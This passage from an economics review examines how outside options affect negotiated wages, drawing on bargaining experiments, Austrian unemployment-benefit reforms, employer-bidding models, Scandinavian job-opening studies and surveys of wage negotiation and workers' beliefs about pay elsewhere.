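Only the last figure is statistically compatible with the predicted value of 1, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.72 to 1.02. The interval for simultaneous demands with no payoff above half is 0.05 to 0.46, which excludes even half the predicted response.

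The gap between the two procedures probably comes from the difficulty of coordinating. Suppose the candidate in Example 1 has to name a demand without knowing whether the firm will demand 0.4 or 0.5. A demand of 0.5 succeeds either way. A demand of 0.6, the split-the-difference share, succeeds only if the firm demands 0.4, and otherwise leaves the candidate with 0.3. The candidate must therefore be at least two-thirds sure that the firm will demand 0.4 for 0.6 to be worth demanding. In unstructured bargaining, the candidate can propose 0.6 and lower the demand if the firm ignores it. In Example 2, a demand of 0.5 is not a safe choice, because the candidate can get 0.7 from the market.

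Failure was common under both procedures, even though both players knew every figure and could always gain by agreeing. The two players' combined disagreement payoffs averaged about 69% of the available money, so a failed negotiation wasted nearly a third of it. If the pairs that failed were otherwise typical, failures wasted about 12% of the available money under simultaneous demands and about 6% under unstructured bargaining. Models of rapid offers under full information predict no such losses in unstructured bargaining. The two-minute deadline may not be the main cause of the failures there, since two thirds of the bargainers who failed to agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

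Other designs produced intermediate responses. Fischer and colleagues (2007) let players submit an ambitious demand and a fallback that counted if the ambitious demands were incompatible. Anbarci and Feltovich calculated a combined response of 0.71 for the ambitious demands and 0.78 for the fallbacks. In the ultimatum game, where the proposer's demand should follow the responder's disagreement payoff exactly, Fischer and colleagues found 76% of the predicted response. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues (2013) found 45% for proposers' offers and 55% for the least that responders would accept.

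Although the theory for these games favours split-the-difference, the 2017 results look partly like deal-me-out, with weak responses to disagreement payoffs when both sides would accept an even split and strong responses when one would not. The strong responses don't distinguish between the rules, because both predict a combined response of 1 once a player's disagreement payoff exceeds half the total. When an even split is acceptable to both sides, split-the-difference still predicts 1, but pure deal-me-out predicts zero. The response of 0.68 in unstructured bargaining falls between these predictions.

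### Two rules in the lost wallet game

Dufwenberg, Servátka and Vadovič (2016), in *Honesty and Informal Agreements*, compared the two rules in a game where their predictions differ widely. They had 308 University of Arizona undergraduates play once each. Player A chooses between Out and In. In one version, Out gives A $10 and B nothing. If A chooses In, B decides how to divide $30 between them.

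Before playing, some pairs could negotiate a binding contract by alternating offers, with no time limit and no penalty for delay beyond the time spent. Either player could quit the talks. If A would choose Out after a failed negotiation, the disagreement payoffs are $10 for A and nothing for B. Split-the-difference then gives A $20 and B $10, while deal-me-out gives each of them $15. If A is the candidate, A's payoffs under the two rules correspond to wages of about 1.67 and 1.50, respectively.

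Of the 24 pairs in this version, 22 agreed on $15 each. The other two gave B $14 and $20, so no pair chose the split-the-difference division. In a second version, Out gave both players $5, and both rules predicted an even split. Of the 27 pairs in that version, 20 agreed on $15 each, five chose another division and two failed to agree. Moving $5 from A's alternative to B's had no statistically significant effect on the agreements.

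This result is weaker evidence against split-the-difference than it looks, because the disagreement payoffs are uncertain. Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that both players would act selfishly after a failed negotiation, so A would choose Out. In a control group that played the first version without negotiating, about two thirds of the A players chose In, and many of the B players gave back half. Averaged over the whole group, A got about $10 and B about $13.

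If negotiators expected something similar if they failed to agree, B's disagreement payoff was about $13 instead of zero. Splitting the remaining $7 evenly would give A about $13.50 and B about $16.50, not far from what the pairs agreed on. Both pairs that failed to agree in the second version went on to play In, which suggests the concern is real. In the other experiments described here, the experimenter pays the disagreement payoffs directly, so players don't have to guess them.

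Other pairs made non-binding agreements, and most again chose $15 each. But when Out gave both players $5, eight of the 26 agreements for A to choose In set B's share above $15. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain these larger shares as compensation for B's temptation to break the promise and keep everything. An employment contract's wage terms are closer to the binding treatment.

### Why agreements respond so little

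Equal splits clearly account for much of the weak response to disagreement payoffs. In the 2017 experiment, their share of agreements fell from about half to less than a tenth once one player would lose money by splitting evenly, while the response to disagreement payoffs rose. The reason people choose equal splits is less clear. Players may care about fairness, or they may settle on half because it is what Thomas Schelling called a focal point, the one division that each expects the other to think of.

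A dislike of inequality can generate this pattern without any focal point. Suppose the candidate and the firm each lose half a unit of utility for every unit they end up behind the other, whether or not they agree. If the firm's market payoff is 0.1, the wage in the Nash solution stays at 1.50 until the candidate's market payoff passes 0.26. The wage is about 1.53 in Example 1 and 1.78 in Example 2, compared with 1.60 and 1.80 for players who care only about their own money. Fairness therefore affects the wage more when outside options are modest than when they are good.

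Two experiments that Anbarci and Feltovich review suggest that people care about more than the size of the gap between their payoffs. Güth and colleagues (2001) gave proposers in an ultimatum game a choice between demanding 85% and one alternative, which was 45%, 50% or 55%. Proposers chose 85% much less often when the alternative was exactly half. A dislike of inequality that grows steadily with the gap can't easily explain why 50% differed so much from both 45% and 55%. Falk and colleagues (2003) found that responders rejected a demand of 80% much more often when the proposer could have asked for half than when the only alternative was 20%, 100% or another 80%. The payoffs from accepting and rejecting were the same in every case, so responders must have been judging the choice the proposer made.

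Some evidence supports the fairness account. In face-to-face bargaining studied by Hoffman and Spitzer (1982), one player could get about 80% of the money without any agreement, yet a substantial number of pairs split it evenly. The favoured player gave up money to do so, which neither bargaining rule allows. Participants met in person and signed a record of the agreement together, so they may have been motivated by embarrassment as well as principle. In the experiment by Heggedal and colleagues discussed earlier, some people also gave up money by leaving to avoid an unequal deal.

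Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) also tested concern for the other side, by having participants exchange offers with either a person or an AI agent based on GPT. Participants agreed sooner when the agent's earnings could affect another participant's payment, as expected if they cared who got the money. But they agreed no sooner with a person than with the agent, which makes concern for a human opponent look less important. Both findings are about when people settle, not how they divide the money.

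Players may also fail to press an advantage that they don't feel they deserve. For this reason, participants in the 2017 experiment had to earn their disagreement payoffs. When no disagreement payoff exceeded half the amount being divided, they still responded about as weakly as participants in the 2013 experiment, who got theirs by chance. This comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in other ways. Feltovich later varied only how players got their disagreement payoffs and found that players who earned them were more responsive, by a small but significant amount. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985) found that telling players it was acceptable to use their advantage mattered more than making them earn it. Even when players were told this and had earned their advantage, favoured players on average got less than their disagreement payoff.

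There is less evidence that inexperience explains the weak response. Responses in the 2017 experiment were somewhat stronger in the last bargaining round than in the first, but the differences were at most weakly significant. Participants bargained only five times, so slower learning may have gone undetected. In the 2013 experiment, however, the response was weak in both early and late rounds.

When neither side's disagreement payoff exceeded half the total, the combined response was 0.25 with simultaneous demands and 0.68 when people exchanged proposals. Fairness and the appeal of an even split should be similar under both procedures, so most of the shortfall from the Nash prediction under simultaneous demands seems to come from the risk of incompatible demands. Fairness or focal points would account for the rest. Salary negotiations nearly always allow more than one message, so 0.68 is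 the more relevant figure for hiring.

### From a £10 sum to a salary

Student experiments are a good way to test whether a theory describes how people bargain when its assumptions hold. If an outside option of known value has half the predicted effect on anonymous strangers who can see every payoff, the theory is missing something, and better wage data would not fix it. Students are also roughly similar in age and education to the candidates for many first jobs.

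The experiments are less useful for predicting how many pounds a rival offer adds to a salary. In the unstructured treatment of the 2017 experiment, favoured players took 56% of the sum when they agreed, compared with about 58.5% under split-the-difference. The difference is 25p in each negotiation, which is little to give up to avoid an argument. On a surplus of £10,000 a year it would be £250, and a candidate might argue harder for that. The response in the 2013 experiment stayed weak when the stakes changed moderately, but those changes were tiny compared with a salary.

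Recruiters also differ from the participants in Aberdeen, who each bargained five times. A recruiter may negotiate hundreds of salaries, with a budget to meet and colleagues to compare notes with, so the experiment could overstate the effect of fairness in hiring. Its anonymity could make it understate that effect, because a candidate and a manager who expect to work together have more reason to avoid a deal that one of them resents.

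An even split also requires both sides to know the size of the surplus. Laboratory participants could see a sum of £10 or $30 and easily work out half. A candidate rarely knows how much the firm would gain from the hire, and the firm rarely knows the least the candidate would take, so neither can identify the wage that divides the surplus evenly. If participants responded weakly to outside options mostly because of the appeal of an even split, outside options could affect salaries more than they affect divisions of £10. But a candidate's outside option is also harder to observe in hiring, which could make its effect smaller.

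## Evidence from wages and policy changes

Outside the laboratory, a worker's output and the pay other employers would offer usually rise together. A nurse who qualifies as a specialist becomes more valuable both to their current hospital and to its rivals, so a later raise is weak evidence about bargaining. Researchers therefore look for events that change a worker's alternatives without changing the worker's output, such as a benefit reform or a vacancy where the worker's sister is employed.

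### Unemployment benefits in Austria

In four reforms, Austria raised unemployment benefits for some earnings groups but not others. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) used these reforms in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* to measure how much the wages of employed workers respond to the value of not having a job.

| Reform | Who became entitled to more |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Workers earning less than about 4,100 schillings |
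| 1985 | Higher earners, as the maximum benefit rose by 29% |
| 1989 | Workers earning less than about 12,600 schillings |
| 2001 | Workers earning less than about 20,500 schillings, roughly the lowest third |

For each reform, Jäger and colleagues compare workers whose benefits changed with workers in neighbouring earnings brackets whose benefits stayed the same. They compare the two groups' wage growth in the reform year with their wage growth in earlier years. In the most detailed version, they compare workers within the same firm.

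Austria suits this test because workers who quit can claim unemployment benefits after a 28-day wait. A higher benefit therefore improves what they would get by quitting. In the United States, workers who quit are generally not eligible, so a similar reform would do little to strengthen their threat to leave.

Wages hardly changed. For each extra schilling of benefits, wages changed by an estimated −0.007 schillings after one year and −0.014 after two, with standard errors of 0.012 and 0.024. The 95% confidence intervals exclude increases above about 0.03 schillings.

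The Nash prediction comes from the search model's wage equation, in which β is the worker's bargaining weight and φ is the weight of the going wage in the worker's outside option. Raising the benefit by one unit raises the wage by

(1 − β)(1 − φ) / (1 − (1 − β)φ).

Jäger and colleagues estimate that workers who lose or leave a job can expect to spend about 10.4% of their time on benefits afterwards, so 1 − φ is 0.104. They set β to about 0.1, the average in studies of rent sharing, which measure how much of a change in a firm's productivity reaches its workers' pay. With these figures, the predicted response is 0.48. Of this, 0.09 is the direct effect of the higher benefit, and 0.39 arises because the worker's future employers would also have to pay more. Some people out of work receive no benefits, which weakens this feedback and lowers the prediction to 0.24.

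The next table sets the simpler model's predictions for several values of β beside the measured responses.

| Bargaining weight, β | Wage response to one unit of the firm's productivity | Wage response to one unit of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Measured | about 0.10 | about 0, at most 0.03 |

No single row matches both measurements. The small response to productivity requires a worker with little bargaining power, but the lack of response to benefits requires one who takes at least three quarters of the surplus. This contradiction is stronger evidence against the Nash model with unemployment as the outside option than the gap between 0.48 and zero, because it doesn't depend on choosing β in advance.

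The Austrian result gives a less precise estimate of how wages respond to outside options in general than of how they respond to benefits. Benefits make up only a tenth of the outside option, so a ceiling of 0.03 on the wage response per unit of benefits corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.25 per unit of outside option. Workers' earnings also change over time, so after two years those classed as affected had on average only about half of the extra benefit. Correcting for that raises the two-year ceiling to about 0.4. Both ceilings are below the 0.5 that split-the-difference predicts.

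The main threat to the study is that the two groups earn different amounts, so anything else that held back low earners' pay in a reform year could hide a real effect. Jäger and colleagues tested for this by pretending the reforms had happened in earlier years, and found no significant difference between the groups in their main specifications. The 1985 reform also affected higher earners, so a hidden shock would have had to affect different parts of the pay scale at different times.

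### Why benefits may not move wages

One explanation, which the data leave open, is that unemployment is the wrong outside option. A worker with a good offer from another employer would bargain on the basis of that offer, not unemployment benefits. Benefits should still matter to people hired straight out of unemployment, who have no current employer to fall back on. The estimates for this group are negative, but their standard errors range from 0.14 to 0.23, too large to rule out a response of 0.24. Among all workers who had recently been out of work, the response was no larger than average after one year, though there was some sign of a larger response after two years.

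Unemployment may instead be the right alternative but not bind. An employee who asks for a raise keeps the current wage while talks continue. The threat to quit is credible only if unemployment is better than the current job, and a benefit of around half of previous pay seldom makes it so. In Hall and Milgrom's delay model, benefits also have little effect on the wages of people already in work, though they have some effect on those of unemployed applicants.

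Jäger and colleagues divided workers into 14 groups by the share of time they could expect to spend on benefits after leaving their jobs. That share ranged from about 2% to nearly 20%, and the wage response predicted by Nash bargaining ranged from about 0.15 to above 0.60. The measured response was close to zero in every group. The outside option principle implies this result if hardly anyone in any group would rather be unemployed. But some workers must be close to quitting, and their wages should respond strongly. In firms that pay all kinds of workers relatively little, the response was near zero after one year and about 0.09 after two, which is only weak evidence of such an effect.

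Austrian firms have room to bargain over wages even though collective agreements cover about 95% of workers. The agreements set minimum rates, and average pay in manufacturing exceeded them by more than 20%. Employers may still not bargain with workers individually. If a works council bargained for everyone, the average benefit increase in the firm should affect wages more than each worker's own. Using that average, Jäger and colleagues found wage responses of 0.04 after one year and 0.07 after two in their most detailed specification, and could rule out anything above 0.16.

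Wage posting doesn't necessarily explain the result either, because a firm that posts a wage still has to attract people who could stay on benefits, so its posted wage may rise with benefits. Jäger and colleagues also found no effect among white-collar workers, among men or where unemployment was low, although surveys suggest that bargaining is more common in such groups. In neighbouring Germany, Caldwell and colleagues found that most of the firms they surveyed were willing to bargain individually.

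Slow pay reviews and workers' ignorance of their benefits look less important as explanations for why wages did not respond to benefit changes. In a 2006 survey, Austrian employees expected benefits to replace 64% of their earnings on average, close to the true average of 65%. Wages also did not respond in firms where pay varied a lot between workers, or in new jobs.

The first two explanations fit the evidence best, but they are hard to tell apart using the benefit reforms. Both imply that an offer from another employer should affect wages more than benefits do, at least when the offer is good enough to take.

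### Two employers bidding for one worker

Pierre Cahuc, Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin modelled such offers in *Wage Bargaining with On-the-Job Search* (2006). In their model, an employed worker occasionally hears from another firm, which competes with the current employer. Each firm can bid up to the full value of what the worker would produce for it. The more productive firm wins, and the worker bargains with it, using the losing firm's highest bid as the outside option.

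Suppose a worker produces 100 at the current firm and last bargained with an alternative worth 60. If we ignore the value of future raises, the wage is 60 + β(100 − 60). The next table shows what happens when a rival appears.

| What the worker would produce at the rival | Outcome | Wage if β = 0 | Wage if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | Stays | 60 | 68 |
| 50 | Stays, with no raise | 60 | 68 |
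| 80 | Stays, with a raise | 80 | 84 |
| 120 | Moves | 100 | 104 |

The rival that could pay 50 has no effect because the worker already has a better alternative. The rival that could pay 80 raises the outside option by 20 and the wage by 20(1 − β). So even a worker with no bargaining power gets a raise when two firms compete. As in the outside option principle, poor offers have no effect and better ones can have a large effect. But here an offer has to beat the last alternative the worker used, rather than an equal share of the surplus.

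Cahuc and colleagues estimated the model with French data on firms and their workers. They found that workers with low or intermediate skills had no significant bargaining power and that highly skilled workers had a modest amount. Competition between employers did more than bargaining power to raise wages above the value of being out of work.

These are structural estimates, the values that make the model reproduce patterns in the data. The data include wages and job changes but not rejected offers, so the results depend on assuming that employers match rival bids. If many employers refuse to match, the model counts raises that had another cause as effects of competition.

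Low bargaining power also makes one Austrian finding harder to explain. With β = 0, a worker hired out of unemployment should get only the value of being unemployed, so in this simple version the starting wage should follow benefits one for one. The Austrian estimates for new hires from unemployment are imprecise, but precise enough to rule out a one-for-one response. Selection could distort them, because a benefit reform may change who becomes unemployed and which jobs they accept.

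### News of openings

If employers match outside offers, workers who hear about more openings should earn more even if they don't change jobs. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, tested this with monthly Danish payroll records from 2008 to 2016. They reasoned that people hear about jobs from former coworkers. Two employees doing the same work at the same firm may have different former coworkers, so only one of them may hear that another firm is expanding.

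For each worker, Caldwell and Harmon listed everyone who had been a coworker in the previous three years and had since moved to another firm (a median of 60 contacts per worker). They then counted the new positions at each contact's current firm and averaged the counts.

Ten more new positions per contact, about one standard deviation, raised the chance of changing jobs that month by 15%. Almost all the extra moves were to firms where the worker had a former coworker. Average earnings rose by about $50 a year, just over 0.1% of a typical salary, but most workers got nothing. If the whole gain went to people who renegotiated because of the news, their base pay rose by 11%. Caldwell and Harmon think this figure is probably too high, because workers who expect a chance to renegotiate may go looking for news.

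Two findings support the bidding model. First, only the top tenth of values for new openings led to more job changes, while the top three tenths led to higher pay. This fits the model because a rival must outbid the present firm to hire the worker but only has to beat the worker's last alternative to cause a raise. Second, workers who stayed gained about 20% as much as those who moved. They would gain nothing if all firms posted wages and refused to renegotiate, and as much as movers if wages followed the market price of their skills.

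The effect for professionals was about twice that for technicians and nearly five times that for the least skilled group. Within each skill group, women gained less than men. Openings at the firms of former coworkers in other regions led to some moves but no raises, perhaps because employers doubted that workers would relocate.

The main threat is that former coworkers have similar skills, so rising demand for those skills could expand the contacts' firms and raise the worker's own pay without any news or bargaining. Caldwell and Harmon's best check uses people the worker would soon work with but hadn't yet met. They should also have similar skills but are unlikely to pass on news. Openings at their firms had no effect on the worker's pay. The results for former coworkers also held among people in the same occupation at the same firm, and when the expansion came from foreign demand for the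 products of the contacts' firms.

Fredriksson, Gülümser and Hensvik (2025), in *Outside Job Opportunities and the Gender Gap in Pay*, used job openings at the workplaces of parents and siblings in Sweden. Family contacts have an advantage over coworkers because men and women tend to have worked in different firms but have much the same kinds of parents and siblings, so the openings they hear about through family should be equally good. The pay, productivity and location of the relatives' workplaces did not differ significantly between men and women.

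Among white-collar workers in private firms, men's pay at their current employer rose in years when a relative's workplace hired someone in their field, but women's did not. This hiring made both men and women more than four times as likely to move to the relative's workplace, though such moves were rare to begin with. Women, too, evidently heard about the openings and valued them.

Fredriksson and colleagues describe the average effect on the pay gap as small. They estimate that only about 30% of openings were good enough to support a raise but not good enough to make the worker leave. After adjusting for this, they find that the different responses explain about half of the growth in the pay gap between men and women in the same job. That gap widens by about 0.4 percentage points a year over the first seven years.

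They attribute the difference to negotiation, with women less likely to use an outside opportunity to ask for more. But payroll records don't show who asked, and employers who turned down women's requests could produce the same pattern. In either case, two workers with the same outside option end up with different wages, which none of the simple bargaining rules allow unless the workers differ in bargaining power. Men and women may also have different outside options. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, measure a worker's options by how widely similar workers are spread across types of job. In Germany, women's options are narrower, partly because women commute shorter distances.

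Blue-collar workers in Sweden, who have very little scope to negotiate individually, also moved to relatives' workplaces when these were hiring, but their pay in their existing jobs did not change. This supports the view that outside offers raise pay through individual bargaining. A general rise in demand for the workers' skills would probably raise pay even without such bargaining, at least where collective agreements allow it.

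The study's main weakness is that its data don't include job offers. Some workers never heard about the opening and others would not have got the job, so the estimates probably understate the effect of a real offer. An opening could also coincide with some other change in the worker's prospects, although the pay of workers with and without openings followed similar paths in the years before the openings.

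### A raise in the second job

The outside option is easier to observe for people with two jobs, because payroll records show what the other employer pays. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* examines such workers in Washington State. When the second job pays more, a worker could credibly ask the main employer for a raise or fewer hours.

When workers got a raise in a second job, their wages in the main job rose only slightly. This effect was precisely estimated and came mainly from the best-paid quarter of workers, who were no more likely to leave the main job. In the lowest-paid quarter, a raise in the second job made workers more likely to leave the main one but brought no significant raise there, a pattern that wage posting predicts.

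A common cause could still raise pay in both jobs, such as a skill the worker has just acquired. This would make bargaining look more important than it is, so it can't explain the small response. But a part-time second job may be a poor substitute for the main one. If it can't offer enough hours, a raise there may do little to strengthen the worker's threat to leave the main job.

### The employer a worker came from

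The bidding model also predicts that the same person will start at a higher wage when hired away from a more productive employer, because the new firm has to beat a higher bid. In the earlier example, the worker who moved to the firm where output was 120 earned 104 because the old firm could bid 100. If the old firm could have bid only 70, the new wage would have been 80.

In *It Ain't Where You're from, It's Where You're At*, Di Addario, Kline and colleagues (2021) used Italian data to separate the part of the hiring wage associated with a worker's previous firm (the origin effect) from the part associated with the hiring firm (the destination effect). They found that destination effects vary more than 13 times as much across firms as origin effects.

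The simple formula shows why this is hard to reconcile with the bidding model. The starting wage weights output at the old firm by 1 − β and output at the new one by β. If output varies equally across both sets of firms, a variance ratio of 13 requires β/(1 − β) to be about 3.6, so β is about 0.78. Di Addario and colleagues use a richer model and also conclude that workers would need implausibly strong bargaining power. The Austrian reforms provide quite different data but imply a similar β. Both figures conflict with the 0.1 found in studies of rent sharing.

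A simpler explanation for the Italian result would be that each firm sets pay by its own policy, whoever it hires. The comparison relies on workers who change employers, so it could be biased if people move just when their own prospects are changing. Workers may also have left before their old employer could bid, in which case that employer would have no influence on the new wage, however productive it was.

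This conflicts less with the Danish and Swedish findings than it seems to. In those studies, raises were small on average and went mostly to professionals, or to white-collar men. If only a minority of employers match outside offers, news of an opening can lead to a large raise for a few people, even though the previous employer has little effect on most hires' starting pay.

### Few employers to choose from

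These studies all compare individuals, so they miss anything that changes the wage for a whole local market. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024), in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options*, studied American occupations in which a few employers do most of the local hiring. According to a Cato Institute summary, their data cover more than 100,000 local labour markets from 2011 to 2019.

Concentration may be high because a local economy is in decline, which would lower wages anyway. Schubert and colleagues therefore used changes in large firms' nationwide hiring. When a national chain expands everywhere, its share of hiring rises most in places where it was already large, for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

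Schubert and colleagues compared a worker facing the median level of employer concentration with one at the 95th percentile. The higher level lowered wages by 10.7 log points (about 10%) in occupations that people seldom leave for another, such as registered nursing, and by 3 log points (about 3%) in occupations that people often leave, such as bank telling. An earlier version of the study, which used 16 million résumés to trace moves between occupations, reported smaller effects.

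The contrast between nurses and bank tellers matters more for bargaining theory than either figure alone. When both groups lose the same local employers in their own occupation, tellers' wages fall by less than nurses' because tellers can more easily take another kind of job, which leaves them with better outside options.

The estimates still don't identify a bargaining rule, because a firm that posts wages can also pay less when its workers have nowhere else to work. The main threat to the estimates is that a large firm's national expansion may affect local wages in other ways, such as by increasing demand for labour. Higher demand would raise wages and hide some of the harm from concentration.

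Bargaining models predict that employers' wages affect one another. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand tested this in 2012 by comparing cities where different industries had grown, and found that wages in one industry depended on what other local industries paid.

### Pass-through by type of outside option

Only the Austrian study measures the wage response to a known sum of money. The others measure responses to job openings, pay elsewhere or local market conditions, so their figures can't be ranked.

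| Outside option | Study | Change considered | Wage response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefits | Jäger and colleagues, Austria | One more unit of benefits | About 0 after one or two years, at most 0.03 |
| Bid from a rival firm | Cahuc and colleagues, France | One more unit of the best losing bid | 1 − β in the simple version: near 1 for low and intermediate skills, less for high skills (implied by the model) |
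| Openings at former coworkers' firms | Caldwell and Harmon, Denmark | Ten more new positions per contact | About $50 a year on average, and up to 11% of base pay for those who renegotiate |
| Openings at relatives' workplaces | Fredriksson and colleagues, Sweden | At least one opening in the worker's field | Small rise for white-collar men, none for white-collar women or blue-collar workers |
| Pay in a second job | *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?*, Washington State | Higher wage in the second job | Small overall, mainly in the best-paid quarter |
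| Previous employer | Di Addario and colleagues, Italy | Being hired from a different firm | Varies less than one thirteenth as much as the effect of the hiring firm |
| Other local employers | Schubert and colleagues, United States | Concentration rises from the median to the 95th percentile | About −10% where few people change occupation, −3% where many do |

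## Surveys: who bargains, and what each side believes the market pays

Payroll records show what people earn, but not whether they negotiated their pay or what either side thought other employers were paying. Researchers have used surveys to check two assumptions of bargaining models: that firms and candidates negotiate wages and, in most versions, that both know what other employers pay.

### How many people bargain

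In *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search*, Hall and Krueger (2012) surveyed American workers by telephone in the summer of 2008. They asked 1,435 people who had started their jobs within the past ten years whether the employer had made a take-it-or-leave-it offer or there had been some bargaining over pay. About 37% reported bargaining.

Brenzel, Gartner and Schnabel (2014), in *Wage bargaining or wage posting?*, put a similar question to employers. In a 2011 survey, 9,260 German establishments reported whether they had negotiated pay with the last person they hired. After weighting the answers to represent all hires, Brenzel and colleagues found that 38% of hires involved pay negotiation.

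In their more recent survey of 772 German firms, Caldwell and colleagues asked how much more a new hire could get than the firm would offer based on qualifications and fit alone. They count a firm as bargaining if the answer is above zero. By this measure, 78% of the firms' workers hold positions where bargaining is possible.

| Survey | What counts as bargaining | Overall | Less skilled | More skilled |
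|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | Worker recalls some bargaining over pay | 37% of workers | 29% of those who did not finish high school | 60% of those with professional training |
| Germany, 2011 | Employer negotiated pay with its latest hire | 38% of hires | 30% where the job required no training | 56% where it required a degree |
| Germany, 2021–22 | Firm can pay equally suitable people differently | 78% of workers | 55% of firms, for people entering the labour market | 95% of firms, for managers |

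The American figures by education are estimates for men who are alike in other respects.

The third survey gives a much higher figure partly because it measures what firms are willing to do, whether or not anyone asks. It also counts first offers that firms adjust to the candidate as bargaining. Suppose the candidate in Example 1 names 1.5 on the application form, and a firm that would otherwise have offered 1.4 offers 1.5. If the candidate accepts, a worker might remember this as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but Caldwell and colleagues would count it as bargaining.

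Such cases seem to be common. Caldwell and colleagues also surveyed 9,756 German workers, and among those with a recent job offer, 57% had named a salary before the firm did. About a third of applicants asked for more after the first offer, close to the share who bargained in the other two surveys. About half of the firms they asked raised the offer, but fewer than a third matched the request.

The 37% and 38% figures are close partly by coincidence. Hall and Krueger sampled workers, while Brenzel and colleagues sampled hires. People in high-turnover jobs make up a larger share of hires than of workers, and they rarely bargain. Hall and Krueger therefore think well under a third of American hires involve bargaining.

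### Which wages are close to a final offer

All three surveys find less bargaining in less skilled jobs. From the American data, Hall and Krueger estimate that 87% of highly educated workers whose jobs involve problem solving, advanced mathematics and long documents had bargained, compared with 6% of unionised workers in physical, repetitive jobs. In Germany, Brenzel and colleagues found negotiation in 64% of hires in professional, scientific and technical services but only 9% in public administration.

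People with weak outside options are also less likely to bargain. German employers negotiated with 46% of the people they hired from other jobs, but only 32% of those hired from unemployment. Where the local unemployment rate was one percentage point higher, the chance of negotiation was 1.3 percentage points lower. The one-offer game, in which the candidate gets no more than the outside option, is therefore most relevant to people whose outside options are weakest.

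A worker who did not bargain may have accepted either a posted wage or a final offer tailored to the candidate. To help separate the two, Hall and Krueger asked whether workers knew before their first interview exactly what the job would pay. In their reference case, a 40-year-old man with a high-school education in a full-time, non-union private job had a 33% chance of having bargained and a 15% chance of having known the exact pay and not bargained. In the remaining half or so of cases, he neither bargained nor knew the exact pay.

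Tailored final offers could be common in that remaining half. Across the whole sample, 47% of workers said the employer had learned their previous pay before making an offer, which would help it judge how little they might accept. But more than 80% of every group had at least a good idea of the pay before the interview, so firms probably had limited room to tailor it. A posted wage better describes the case of unionised blue-collar workers, since about half knew the exact pay in advance and did not bargain.

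### Whether bargaining changed the wage

In their 2010 working paper, Hall and Krueger found that bargainers earned more than other workers with similar characteristics, but the bargainers might have earned the same without bargaining. Workers who could have kept their old jobs earned $2.07 more per hour than those who could not, but they may also have been better workers in ways the survey didn't measure. The 2012 article leaves out these wage comparisons.

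The opposite error is also possible, because a worker who accepted the first offer may have benefited from the firm expecting a counter-offer. Hall and Krueger would have liked to ask workers whether they believed they could make one, but doubted the answers would be usable.

Their data only weakly support the idea that a good alternative encourages bargaining. In the reference case, the estimated chance of bargaining was 46% for a worker who could have kept the old job and 24% for one who could not, but both estimates are imprecise. In the whole sample, the figures were 40% and 35%.

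Caldwell and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect on wages because they could link survey answers to social security records. They compared people in the same occupation and establishment:

- At firms that bargain, workers who came from higher-paying employers earned more than their coworkers. At other firms, the previous employer's pay had no statistically significant effect.
- At firms that bargain, women earned about 5% less than men. At other firms, there was no gap.

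The first result fits the bidding model, in which a new employer has to outbid the old one. It may also help explain why Di Addario and colleagues found so little effect of previous employers in Italy, where collective bargaining is more widespread. But firms choose whether to bargain, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect these comparisons.

The amounts at stake also seem modest. Caldwell and colleagues asked firms to imagine making offers to ten equally suitable candidates with different salary expectations and rival offers. The typical firm expected its highest and lowest final offers to differ by 3% for people entering the labour market, 5% for experienced staff and 10% for managers. These figures are personnel managers' predictions, not records of actual pay.

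Among employed workers who had received an outside offer in the previous six months, 9% moved, and about 12% used the offer to negotiate a raise from their current employer and stayed. Many rejected the outside offer only after several rounds of talks with the other firm. Standard models predict immediate acceptance or rejection when both sides know each other's alternatives, so Caldwell and colleagues conclude that neither side is fully informed.

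### What workers believe they could earn elsewhere

In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth and colleagues used a representative 2019 German survey to ask employees how their pay would change if they had to leave their job and had three months to find another in the same occupation. The median answer was no change.

To judge these answers, Jäger and colleagues estimated what the workers would really have earned, using social security records of how pay changed for coworkers who left the same firm, became unemployed and then found another job. German workers who quit usually wait 12 weeks for unemployment benefits, so the researchers counted only people who received benefits sooner and had therefore probably lost their jobs. Where few coworkers had left a firm, they adjusted its average towards the overall mean to reduce the influence of chance.

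Workers at a firm whose leavers gained 10% expected to gain only about 1.1 percentage points more from leaving than workers at a firm whose leavers gained nothing. If their beliefs were accurate, the difference would be 10 points. For example, someone who earns €3,000 a month and could get €3,300 elsewhere would typically expect only about €3,030. Jäger and colleagues call this anchoring, because workers' beliefs about pay elsewhere stay too close to their current wage.

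The coworkers who left might have had different prospects from those who stayed. But when the survey respondents had themselves left earlier jobs, their pay had changed by about as much as that of other people who left the same firms. Jäger and colleagues also predicted each worker's outside wage from characteristics such as age, education, occupation and current pay, and found almost the same degree of anchoring. Workers also misjudged their relative pay, since about half, rather than a fifth, placed themselves in the middle fifth of their occupation.

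Anchoring makes workers at low-paying firms too pessimistic about their outside wage. Workers at a firm about a quarter of the way up the scale of firm pay underestimated it by about 10 percentage points. These errors cost the most when the offer is final, and low-paid workers are also among the least likely to bargain.

Workers may know more about particular employers than these results suggest. *Firm Pay and Worker Search* (Caldwell, Haegele and Heining, 2024) reports another German survey, which asked workers what they would expect to earn at specific outside firms. Their answers closely followed the firms' actual pay policies. The two findings are compatible if workers know which firms pay well but don't expect to get a job at one.

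### What correct information changed

In 2022, Jäger and colleagues ran an online experiment with 2,468 full-time employees in Germany. They showed about half the participants the average pay of people with the same occupation, age, gender, education and region. Workers who saw this average and had underestimated it by 10 percentage points raised their estimate of their own outside wage by about 5 points compared with the control group.

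A 10-point increase in the wage they expected elsewhere also raised their stated chance of quitting by 2.6 points, from about 23%, and their chance of asking for a raise by 4 points. They planned to ask for slightly more, too.

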